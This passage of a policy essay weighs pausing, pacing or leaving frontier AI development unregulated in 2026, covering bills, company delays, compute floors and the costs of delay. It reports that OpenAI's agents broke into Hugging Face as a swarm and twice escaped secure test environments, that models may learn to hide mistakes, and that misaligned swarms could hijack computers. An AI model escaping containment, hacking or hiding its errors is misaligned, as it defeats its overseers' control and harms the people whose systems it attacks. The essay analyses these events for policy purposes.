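Governments should therefore impose a halt now, before developers train the next generation of models.

The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a useful version of the first premise in *Against Racing to AGI* (2025). At any time, existing safety methods can handle AI systems up to some level of capability, and systems below that level are inside the safety range. A race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work about as well as people, takes systems out of that range sooner and leaves researchers less time to widen it.

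Training from human feedback shows why a method might stop working once models reach some level of capability, because such training depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones. A grader can check a short program, but when a model writes a hundred thousand lines that no grader has time to read, people end up rewarding code that looks right, and the developer may be training the model to hide its mistakes.

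Safety spending is at best indirect evidence for the first premise, because it doesn't determine whether a company is inside the safety range. A company could spend half its research budget on safety and still be outside the range if the problems were hard enough, or spend very little and be well inside it.

Altman has come close to conceding that safety has lagged behind capabilities. In September, according to Common Dreams, he told an interviewer that OpenAI had "needed more time to catch up with safety, alignment, and security". The admission is significant because he has a commercial interest in appearing to be in control. But nobody can measure the upper limit of the safe range, so people who agree about every incident can still disagree about whether today's models are outside it.

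The evidence that competition prevents AI companies from stopping comes largely from people at those companies. Samuel Marks, an Anthropic employee quoted by Common Dreams, said that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad. He thought they carry on partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe they are racing "less responsible" rivals. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries would pause too. In February, Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on a similar condition. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office cited both remarks in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* to argue that the industry's own leaders would welcome a slowdown.

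If these executives mean what they say, each is waiting for the others to stop, and a law could make all the American companies stop together, which none of them can arrange alone. But both men also included other countries in their conditions, and an American law could not meet that requirement. Companies can also stop some work without a law, as OpenAI did when it halted part of its post-training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. Supporters of a pause can fairly reply that two weeks is a short time to solve problems that have occupied researchers for years.

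The third premise explains the urgency. Governments usually regulate a technology after it has hurt people, and they can often repair much of the damage. That approach fails if the first serious accident is irreversible, such as the release of an engineered virus or the permanent loss of control over an AI system. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. This is a personal judgement that no experiment could confirm. The break-ins of summer 2026 are evidence that developers sometimes lose control of a model, but not that the loss would be permanent, since OpenAI could find its prototype and deactivate it.

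Supporters of pacing can accept everything up to this point, but supporters of a pause also claim that a halt is the surest remedy. A simple model shows why one might believe this. Suppose capability and the top of the safety range both start at 50 on some scale, and capability rises by 10 points a year while the top of the safety range rises by 4. After a year, capability is at 60 and the top of the safety range is at 54. If developers then halt, safety catches up in a year and a half. If they instead slow capability growth to 2 points a year, safety takes three years to catch up, and every model they build before then is still outside the range. If they slow it to 4 points a year, safety never catches up.

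This is the reasoning behind Sanders's remark about the brakes. Slowing down may be enough while models are still inside the safety range, but once they have left it, every further advance takes them to a level that nobody knows how to make safe. But the numerical model assumes that safety research continues at the same pace during the halt. If it fell from 4 points a year to 1, closing the six-point gap would take six years. A halt to training would also leave the AI model at level 60 in use until the gap closed, so a supporter who accepts this argument would probably also want limits on how people use existing models.

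A short calculation shows how much depends on this last premise. Let *p* be the chance of an irreversible catastrophe without a pause, *r* the fraction of that chance that a pause would remove, *L* the loss if the catastrophe happened and *C* the cost of pausing. A pause is worth its cost when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

If *p* is 10%, Hubinger's figure, and the catastrophe would be a thousand times as bad as the losses from pausing, then a pause is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than 1%, from 10% to below 9.9%. Many people find the case for a pause compelling because they only have to believe that it would help a little.

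But *r* could also be negative. A pause would make a catastrophe more likely if it let a less careful developer take the lead or was followed by rushed training. The enormous loss would then count against pausing, and a larger loss would strengthen the case against it. The argument therefore depends most on its fourth premise.

### Whether to pause before negotiating

Hassabis and Amodei would slow down if others did. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, instead thinks a pause should come before negotiation with China.

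Pausing before negotiating is attractive because the pause wouldn't have to wait for an agreement. Arms control talks can last for years, and AI companies now release new models within weeks of each other. If the United States negotiated first, the models that worried the negotiators might be obsolete before they agreed on anything. A country that has already paused can also offer to extend its pause, which may be more persuasive than an offer to pause later. But it has less to trade, because the other side already has the restraint it wanted.

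Sanders and Casar's bill follows the same order, since the domestic pause would start immediately and the government would pursue international agreements alongside it. Sanders told Cappelletti that avoiding the most dangerous forms of AI would ultimately require cooperation with China, and cited Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev as a model. The treaty is a good precedent for rivals reaching an agreement, but a weaker one for pausing first, because it came after long negotiations and neither country had disarmed before it.

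### Public opinion and the November elections

A pause also has political appeal apart from the safety argument. In a Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek, more than half of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies, and 91% thought the country should establish safety guardrails for AI.

Politicians can easily read too much into the 91%, because "guardrails" might mean anything from safety tests to a complete ban, and someone who opposes any halt could answer yes. The distrust of executives is more useful to supporters of a pause, because it weakens the main alternative, relying on companies to stop when they should. JB Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said in September that the only protections in place in the United States were "completely voluntary", according to Common Dreams. People who distrust the executives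 have little reason to be satisfied with voluntary protections, although mandatory testing might satisfy them as much as a pause would.

Another poll, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, came closer to the question. Of the 2,000 American adults surveyed, 64% thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The institute campaigns for such a ban. The wording matters here too, because the question concerned "superhuman" AI rather than the next frontier model, and few people would say that a dangerous technology should be developed before anyone has shown it to be safe. Someone in the 64% could still oppose a halt to all training above 10²⁵ operations.

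Some support for stopping new data centres has little to do with loss of control. Cappelletti reported a poll in which 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. Sanders and Slotkin can use that concern to build support for a construction freeze, but voters who want cleaner air or lower electricity bills may lose interest in a pause on training once they get those things.

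Sanders saw the November elections as a sign that opinion was moving his way. He told CNN afterwards that AI had become "a major campaign issue all over the country" and that senators were beginning to wake up. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027, so supporters of a pause have a better chance of getting the hearings Casar requested in August. But many Democrats have not endorsed a pause, and Donald Trump remains president. In August he complained that lawmakers wanted to regulate the industry "out of business" (Rozen, 2026, *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*). If he vetoed a pause, supporters would need two-thirds of both houses to override him.

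## The case for slowing down without stopping

The most prominent advocate of pacing is Dario Amodei, whose own company would have to slow down. He thinks safety work needs time to keep up with capabilities, but he would not stop training to give it that time.

### What Amodei would do with the time

In September, Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. METR later found a similar trend at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers thought that help from AI explained much of the change (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

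His other reason was the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents worked together as a swarm. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That forecast assumes that capabilities keep growing quickly and that alignment does not improve much.

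Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have used the extra time well. Models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any serious extent. He compares studying their alignment to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models misbehave in ways worth studying, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

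This is a good argument for taking more time, but it doesn't show that training should continue. Amodei calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well. If so, researchers could learn from them for a long time without training new ones. To justify further training, he would need to add that some important problems appear only in stronger models, as his comparison with bacteria suggests.

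His September plan has three steps, which companies and governments could take in a different order:

1. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators ongoing access, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
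3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals and has since begun working with evaluators. Without this kind of access for evaluators, a company that agreed to slow down would have to take its competitors' word that they were doing the same.

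### Why he would not stop

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

The concern about authoritarian states counts against a pause that only democracies observe, but much less against one that China also observes. Anthropic had called in June for a globally coordinated pause or slowdown (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Amodei may simply think no such agreement is within reach.

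The benefits matter to him personally because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. But a slowdown also delays cures, and one lasting many years could delay them more than a short pause would.

Amodei's position therefore depends heavily on the belief that companies can keep advancing and stay safe. He writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that good safeguards and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence.

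Amodei also hopes to gain a year or two, but he estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Either export controls must widen that lead or China must slow down as well, and his September plan allows for both. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, notes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the November essay has little on international coordination and seems to imply that a domestic slowdown could be enough. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

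### Five principles for a federal law

In November, Amodei outlined a federal law based on five principles: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to the public, the government could block the company from training it, using it internally, or releasing it.

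The speed limit is a waiting period. After finishing a model with significantly greater capabilities, a company could not use it to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A regulator could lengthen the wait substantially. If a company finished a model on 1 March and had to wait 90 days, its researchers would keep using the older model to develop the next generation until 30 May. Testers could meanwhile look for problems in the new one. The company could keep training throughout, but each new model would start speeding up work on its successor later.

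Much depends on how "significantly" is defined, because a company might split one large advance into several updates, each too small to trigger the wait.

The principle on pacing the frontier would block "the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" without matching improvements in safety and security. A company that could not make those improvements would have to pause. The proposal differs from the Sanders–Casar bill mainly in its default. The bill would stop work above the compute limit until the government had set rules for it, while Amodei would let work continue until a model reached a threshold without adequate safeguards. If regulators could not tell whether the safeguards were adequate, they would probably find it harder to stop a company under his system than to keep one waiting under the bill.

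### What OpenAI and Anthropic have held back

Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI first paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case which could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes this pause and a later two-week halt to part of the company's post-training. Smaller training runs and tests continued.

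The August slowdown also tested OpenAI's promise, quoted by Sanders, to halt development at a critical level of capability until it had strong safeguards. On 7 August the company concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. It then let Astra jobs run if they met its new security requirements and kept a significant number of others on hold. This is consistent with the promise if the new requirements count as strong safeguards, but OpenAI itself decided whether they did.

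Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI paused training again in late September, after its agents escaped another secure test environment. The upgrades it had made since July were not enough. The second pause shows that the company was willing to stop more than once, but also that it had misjudged when it was safe to resume.

In August, Anthropic saw no need for a similar pause. It said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By 30 November, it had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety and security had not improved enough by then.

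*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) describes several other steps the company took at the same time. It is moving more than 100 technical employees off the teams that run its models and make them more capable, and into alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already moved dozens in the preceding months. It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and it limited its own use of one frontier model pending more tests. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capability research, less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei recommends writing into law.

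The staff transfers may matter more than the delay, because they put experienced people on safety work for longer than six weeks. They might barely change Anthropic's published safety share, which counts only compute. The delay is partial because smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects that research to make up for "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Ortutay reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which suggests investors were not worried, although share prices can rise for many reasons.

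### A pace that companies agree on

Altman said in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards and that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). In early September, five state legislators who had led the work on frontier AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California asked the companies to start coordinating at once. In *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down* (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026), they called for a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that the companies would negotiate with each other and third parties could verify.

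The legislators turned to the companies because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. They did not want this to replace state, federal or international action. But competitors can't freely agree to hold back their products, since antitrust law exists largely to prevent such agreements. Amodei warned that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support, so the companies might need help from the governments that the legislators considered too slow.

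The statement also includes a rough exit condition. The companies should work together until progress on safety has "demonstrably surpassed" the pace of their race for capabilities. Taken literally, this compares speeds, so the companies could meet the condition at once by letting capabilities grow slightly more slowly than safety, even if safety methods needed years more to catch up. A better condition would require safety methods to have caught up with the models already in use.

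### Compute floors

The AI Futures Project disagrees with Amodei about how to set the pace. Lifland thinks that, given the current state of risk assessment, regulators would have to make contested judgements about which models to block. He agrees that governments should have the power to block models, but he thinks limiting how much compute companies use for AI research and development is more promising.

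Compute floors are one way to do this. The government would set a minimum share of a company's compute for serving customers and another for safety research, and capability research would get the rest. If the minimum for customers is *c* and the minimum for safety is *s*, capability research can use at most

1 − *c* − *s*

of the company's compute. With floors of 50% for customers and 20% for safety, for example, capability research could use no more than 30%.

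The table applies those floors to a company with 100 units of compute that starts with the split in Gan's model. It shows how the company would have to reallocate its compute, and what it could do a year later if its total had tripled. The floors are invented, but tripling in a year is close to the recent growth rate of OpenAI's compute spending.

| Use of compute | Before the floors | With the floors | A year later, with triple the compute |
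|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 45 | 50 | 150 |
| Safety research | 5 | 20 | 60 |
| Capability research | 50 | 30 | 90 |

At first the rule cuts capability research by 40% and quadruples the compute for safety. A year later, capability research has 90 units, nearly twice as much as before the rule, though without the floors it would have had 150. To hold it at 50 units, the government would have to raise the two floors to a combined 83%. A regulator who wanted to slow progress for long would need to keep raising the floors as companies bought more chips, or set an absolute limit.

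The customer floor makes the rule easier for companies to accept, because they can earn money from the chips they move out of capability research. It also lets the public benefit more from existing models. But the extra revenue helps companies buy more chips, and 30% of those can go to capability research.

A safety floor guarantees only computing time. A company that suddenly had four times as much compute for safety might not have enough researchers or good ideas to use it well, and it would be tempted to relabel other work as safety research. If it labeled 10 units of capability research as safety, the true split would be 40 units for capabilities and 10 for safety. Regulators would therefore need job-by-job records like those Dean and Larsen propose.

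### Bills that would regulate without a pause

Several federal proposals would regulate frontier AI without halting it. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to join a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying their most advanced systems. The Stop Rogue AI Act would produce only voluntary guidelines. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) places it alongside a White House executive order and an OpenAI proposal from the same week.

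Anthropic's federal proposal from June, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would require developers to publish test results and regular risk reports and to engage at least one independent evaluator. Rules like these slow development mainly because complying with them takes time. Amodei's November outline goes further and would limit the speed of development directly.

These proposals also raise the question of preemption, where a federal law stops states from passing their own. Amodei thinks a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. He also wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with the law. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

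Amodei supports three other bills (Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security) on controls for chips and chipmaking equipment. The bills would not slow American developers, but by holding back Chinese competitors they might make it safer for American developers to slow down.

### Too small, and too voluntary

Many people who want a pause welcome these steps but think they are far too small. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. He is more enthusiastic about waiting periods, though he would make them longer than 90 days. The AI Futures Project would still rather pause first and negotiate with China afterwards. Its fallback, if China seemed determined to race regardless, is for American developers to resume but go as slowly as they can without losing.

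Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's strategy. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts good safety practices and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. He concedes that this works best if Anthropic leads the field, and that staying ahead speeds up everyone. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he thinks spreading them doesn't justify racing. Amodei could reply that the other companies would race anyway and have lower standards without Anthropic's example.

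A different criticism is that companies should not set their own pace at all. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think Anthropic's June proposal was a genuine call to slow down, and that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". Anthropic's later delay is some evidence against that, but the company chose how long the delay would last and will decide in January whether safety has improved enough to end it. Embedded evaluators might disagree publicly, but they cannot keep the delay in place.

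The companies accept much of this criticism. In June, OpenAI said in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that democratic processes should decide the pace of AI, not any single lab or company. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, warned in November that people should not trust big technology companies to regulate themselves, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Both companies want the government to write the rules, although some critics suspect they also want rules that would protect them from smaller competitors.

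## The case against a pause or an imposed slowdown

Most opponents of a pause start with China. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said on 3 December that "sitting this race out is not an option" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). That argument depends on what Chinese developers would do during an American pause. But someone who was sure that China would stop too could still object that a pause would delay benefits, protect some companies and give the government more power.

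### Who opposes a slowdown

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that frontier developers use. In September he told CBS News that AI development should go "as fast as we can", though he added that speed should not mean releasing unsafe products (Free Press Journal, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown, Says US Must Move*). He also put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. Weeks earlier, he had said that AI companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). He may therefore object mainly to an imposed slowdown.

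Huang's testimony in December is of limited use here because the hearing was about Nvidia chips reaching China. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told senators that America must win the global AI competition and that open models, which anyone can download and modify, help researchers improve safety. He did not mention a pause or a slowdown.

President Trump wrote on 14 September that the idea of AI taking over the world was a hoax, and that AI and data centres would be the "Greatest Economic Development Engine in History" (post linked in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The next day Speaker Johnson called the industry's warnings about human extinction overstated and said companies could regulate themselves.

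Other Republicans in Congress are less dismissive. Senator Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax" and wanted the industry to write its own rules, some of which Congress could then make law, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was writing an AI bill with a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is co-sponsoring a bill that would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. A legislator can therefore oppose a moratorium and still support giving the government quite drastic emergency powers.

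### Whether the danger is overstated

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more careful case than Huang's in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that a capable model changes little until organisations rebuild their work around it, which usually takes decades. In the meantime, they say, people can control AI with ordinary engineering methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may access, even if alignment fails. Because nobody knows which forecast of AI's future is right, they favour measures that help under all of them, such as better defences against hacking. They think restricting who can build AI would concentrate it in a few companies and leave society more exposed if one of them failed.

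The events of 2026 weaken two parts of this argument. Slow adoption offers little protection inside AI companies, which use their own models before anyone else and already have them write most of their code. And OpenAI's agents escaped from closed environments twice, the second time after the company strengthened its defences.

The advice to strengthen defences is more convincing, because better-protected hospitals, banks and power grids would be useful whether or not governments paused AI. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that extinction forecasts are judgements. Huang's estimate of zero is a judgement too, and it is harder to defend than a low estimate because it leaves no room for error.

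### What delay would cost

Opponents of a pause can draw some of their best arguments from Dario Amodei, even though he wants to slow down. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he suggested that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. If he is right, people will die during a pause from diseases that AI would otherwise have helped to cure.

The loss of income is easier to estimate. Economists at Goldman Sachs calculated in 2023 that generative AI could raise annual world output by 7%, or almost $7 trillion, over ten years. Suppose that a pause moves this whole path later by *T* years without changing its shape. If the gains eventually level off at *B* dollars a year, and a fraction *f* of them depends on future models, the pause costs about

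*f* × *B* × *T*.

The cost grows in proportion to the length of the pause. It also depends on *f*, because companies would still be learning to use existing models. The economist Daron Acemoglu was far more cautious than Goldman Sachs, estimating in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would raise American productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. If the same gain applied to a world economy of $100 trillion, it would be worth about $0.66 trillion a year.

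| Length of pause | Goldman Sachs, all gains delayed | Goldman Sachs, half of gains delayed | Acemoglu, all gains delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $3.5 trillion | $1.8 trillion | $0.3 trillion |
| 1 year | $7 trillion | $3.5 trillion | $0.7 trillion |
| 3 years | $21 trillion | $10.5 trillion | $2 trillion |
| 10 years | $70 trillion | $35 trillion | $6.6 trillion |

The world would lose these sums gradually, and the table does not discount later losses. Both estimates predate AI systems that do substantial research, and neither counts scientific breakthroughs, so they may be much too low. If AI permanently raised annual growth by, say, 1.5 percentage points, each year of delay would leave income about 1.5% lower in every later year than it would have been without the delay.

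Cancer killed about 9.7 million people in 2022, according to the International Agency for Research on Cancer. If future models led to treatments that prevented a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 970,000 more deaths, or roughly 0.012% of the world's population. On a simple count of lives, a one-year pause would therefore be worth it if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than 0.012 percentage points.

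In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, because everyone now alive will eventually die and superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.7% of the world's population. If superintelligence could save them all, a one-year pause would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points to break even, and a ten-year pause by about 7 points.

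Supporters of a pause can reply that people killed by AI would not benefit from a cure for cancer. This is a good argument for a short pause. If the risk is 10%, as Evan Hubinger believes, a one-year pause has to remove only about 7% of that risk to save more lives than the delay loses, even if superintelligence would prevent every death. New drugs also need years of clinical trials, so some treatments would arrive no later if AI designed them a little later. But a ten-year pause would have to remove about 73% of the risk on the same assumption, and few people could be confident that it would.

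These calculations count only people alive today. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept a much longer delay, since extinction would prevent those generations from existing. They also assume that a pause reduces the risk at all, which depends on what researchers would do with the time.

The harm caused by delay is therefore a serious objection to a pause with no fixed end, such as the one Sanders and Casar propose. A six-month pause with a clear exit condition is much easier to defend.

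### Whether a pause would protect today's leaders

Another objection is that the companies asking for a slowdown would gain from it. In October 2025, David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to achieve regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. A month later, the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun similarly accused companies of using dubious studies to scare people into regulating open models out of existence.

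The suspicion has a plausible commercial basis. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that large American developers are warning of risk while cheaper Chinese open models erode their advantage. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic must keep customers from switching to such models to justify their valuations. Huang has also suggested that AI leaders who spread what he calls doomsday narratives have "ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*).

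A halt could protect the leading companies, which would keep selling the best models while nobody else could legally train a better one. The compute limit in the Sanders–Casar bill is also low enough to cover fairly small companies. A chip that sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second needs about 2.8 million hours to perform 10²⁵ operations. At $3 an hour, renting that much chip time would cost about $8 million, which many start-ups can afford.

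Licensing and audits could favour large companies even without a pause. If compliance cost $50 million a year, that would be 0.1% of the $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026, but half the budget of a start-up spending $100 million. A higher compute threshold would exempt the start-up, but it would also exempt more capable models.

But a halt would be a poor way for the leading companies to protect themselves from open models. People could still download existing open models, while the leading companies could no longer release anything better, so customers would have less reason over time to pay extra for their products. An American halt would not bind Chinese developers either, so Anthropic and OpenAI might lose more than they gained. They would benefit far more from a light licensing system, or from rules that restricted open models and let their own training continue.

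Trump's September post points to the same difficulty. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He meant this as a reason for suspicion, but they may believe their own warnings. Or they may expect to help write the rules and keep them from bankrupting anyone.

Opponents of a pause have financial interests too. Nvidia sells chips to developers of both frontier and open models, so a halt would probably reduce its sales. Financial motives on both sides are a good reason to check people's claims, but they don't show who is right about the risk. Some employees also want a stricter halt than their companies do, which is hard to explain as commercial strategy.

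The charge of capture is more convincing against particular rules than against slowing down in general. Amodei's plan, for example, depends on outside evaluators, and Mills reported concerns that some of them are close to the industry and that AI researchers and companies share a pool of investors and funders. A government that relied on evaluators would need to pay them itself or at least stop companies from choosing their own.

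### The power to stop research

Officials who could withhold a charter under the Sanders–Casar bill could use that power to punish a company for its politics. In early 2026 the Trump administration's Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Opponents of a pause can reasonably worry that the same officials might have closed Anthropic down if they had had the power.

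Supporters could limit that power by writing the compute threshold into law, applying it to every company and giving the pause an end date that only Congress could extend. This would remove most of the risk of favouritism during the pause. It would do less to prevent favouritism in granting the charters that follow, because someone has to judge whether each applicant is safe.

A pause would also face court challenges. Developers might argue that it violates the First Amendment, since software can count as speech. In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), a panel of federal appeal judges ruled that the government could not require a mathematician to get a licence before publishing encryption code. The full court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the decision is a weak precedent.

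A limit on training compute would probably be easier to defend in court than a rule requiring a licence to publish. The limit would restrict an industrial process regardless of what the resulting model might write, whereas the encryption rules challenged in *Bernstein* restricted publication. A ban on releasing weights or describing a training method would be closer to those rules. Courts have not yet settled how far training a model is itself a form of expression.

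Companies could also claim compensation under the Fifth Amendment for expensive chips they could no longer use as planned. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month moratorium on building near Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. AI companies would have a weaker claim than the landowners in one respect, because they could still use their chips to serve customers. Courts might rule differently on a pause of many years.

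The bill's ban on superintelligence looks more vulnerable to legal challenge. Criminal laws must state clearly enough what they forbid, and a developer might not know whether a model beats humans in most domains until after training it. Because violations carry up to 20 years in prison, judges would probably examine that definition closely. A compute threshold avoids this problem. The legal objections are therefore a reason to draft a pause narrowly and pass it through Congress, but they don't show that the Constitution forbids one.

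### Whether existing law is enough

Trump wrote in September that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. People who share this view would let companies develop AI freely and hold them responsible for any damage they cause. A company that expects to pay for its mistakes has a reason to prevent them, and it usually knows better than a regulator how to do that.

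The threat of lawsuits appears to be starting to matter. *‘Rogue’ AI raises liability and insurance questions for developers and deployers* (Prickett, 2026) reports that insurers expect multi-million-dollar claims if people sue developers over wrongdoing by AI. Insurers can demand better safeguards before they sell a policy, and they have a financial interest in finding out whether the safeguards work.

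Liability could work fairly well for moderate harms, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital's computers. It works badly for the harms that worry supporters of a pause most, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns, and nobody would be left to sue if AI killed everyone. American agencies typically value a prevented death at more than $10 million when they assess new rules. By that measure, an engineered virus that killed 10 million people would do at least $100 trillion of damage, about 50 times the $2 trillion valuation that Anthropic was seeking.

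Lawsuits also give companies too little reason to worry about near misses. The Hugging Face break-in did little damage, so any compensation would be small, even though the same failure in a more capable model might be disastrous. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed letting courts award punitive damages in such cases, based on the catastrophe that might have happened. That would improve the incentives but require a change in the law. The main federal criminal law against hacking mostly punishes people who break in intentionally, so when an agent breaks in during a test, prosecutors may find no employee who intended it.

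Existing law is a good answer to people who want a pause because of ordinary damage, but it does little to answer those who fear an irreversible catastrophe.

### What the White House has changed

The Trump administration has moved somewhat away from leaving AI companies alone. In January 2025, Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reports that the White House at the time saw AI mainly as a race with China and thought a hands-off policy would win it.

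On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* described this as a return to Biden's policy, although companies could not opt out of Biden's requirement. The administration has since set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. But it still opposes new regulators. Its proposed national framework would create none and would override state AI laws, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

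The most prominent change came on 29 September, when Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The accord is about a page long and says that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

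1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and companies should make sure that models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
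4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord states that turning these measures into law might eventually make sense, but it creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding". If an auditor finds that a company's controls have failed, the company has to fix the problem, but none of the four layers requires it to stop training or delay a release. It can apparently keep working on the model in the meantime.

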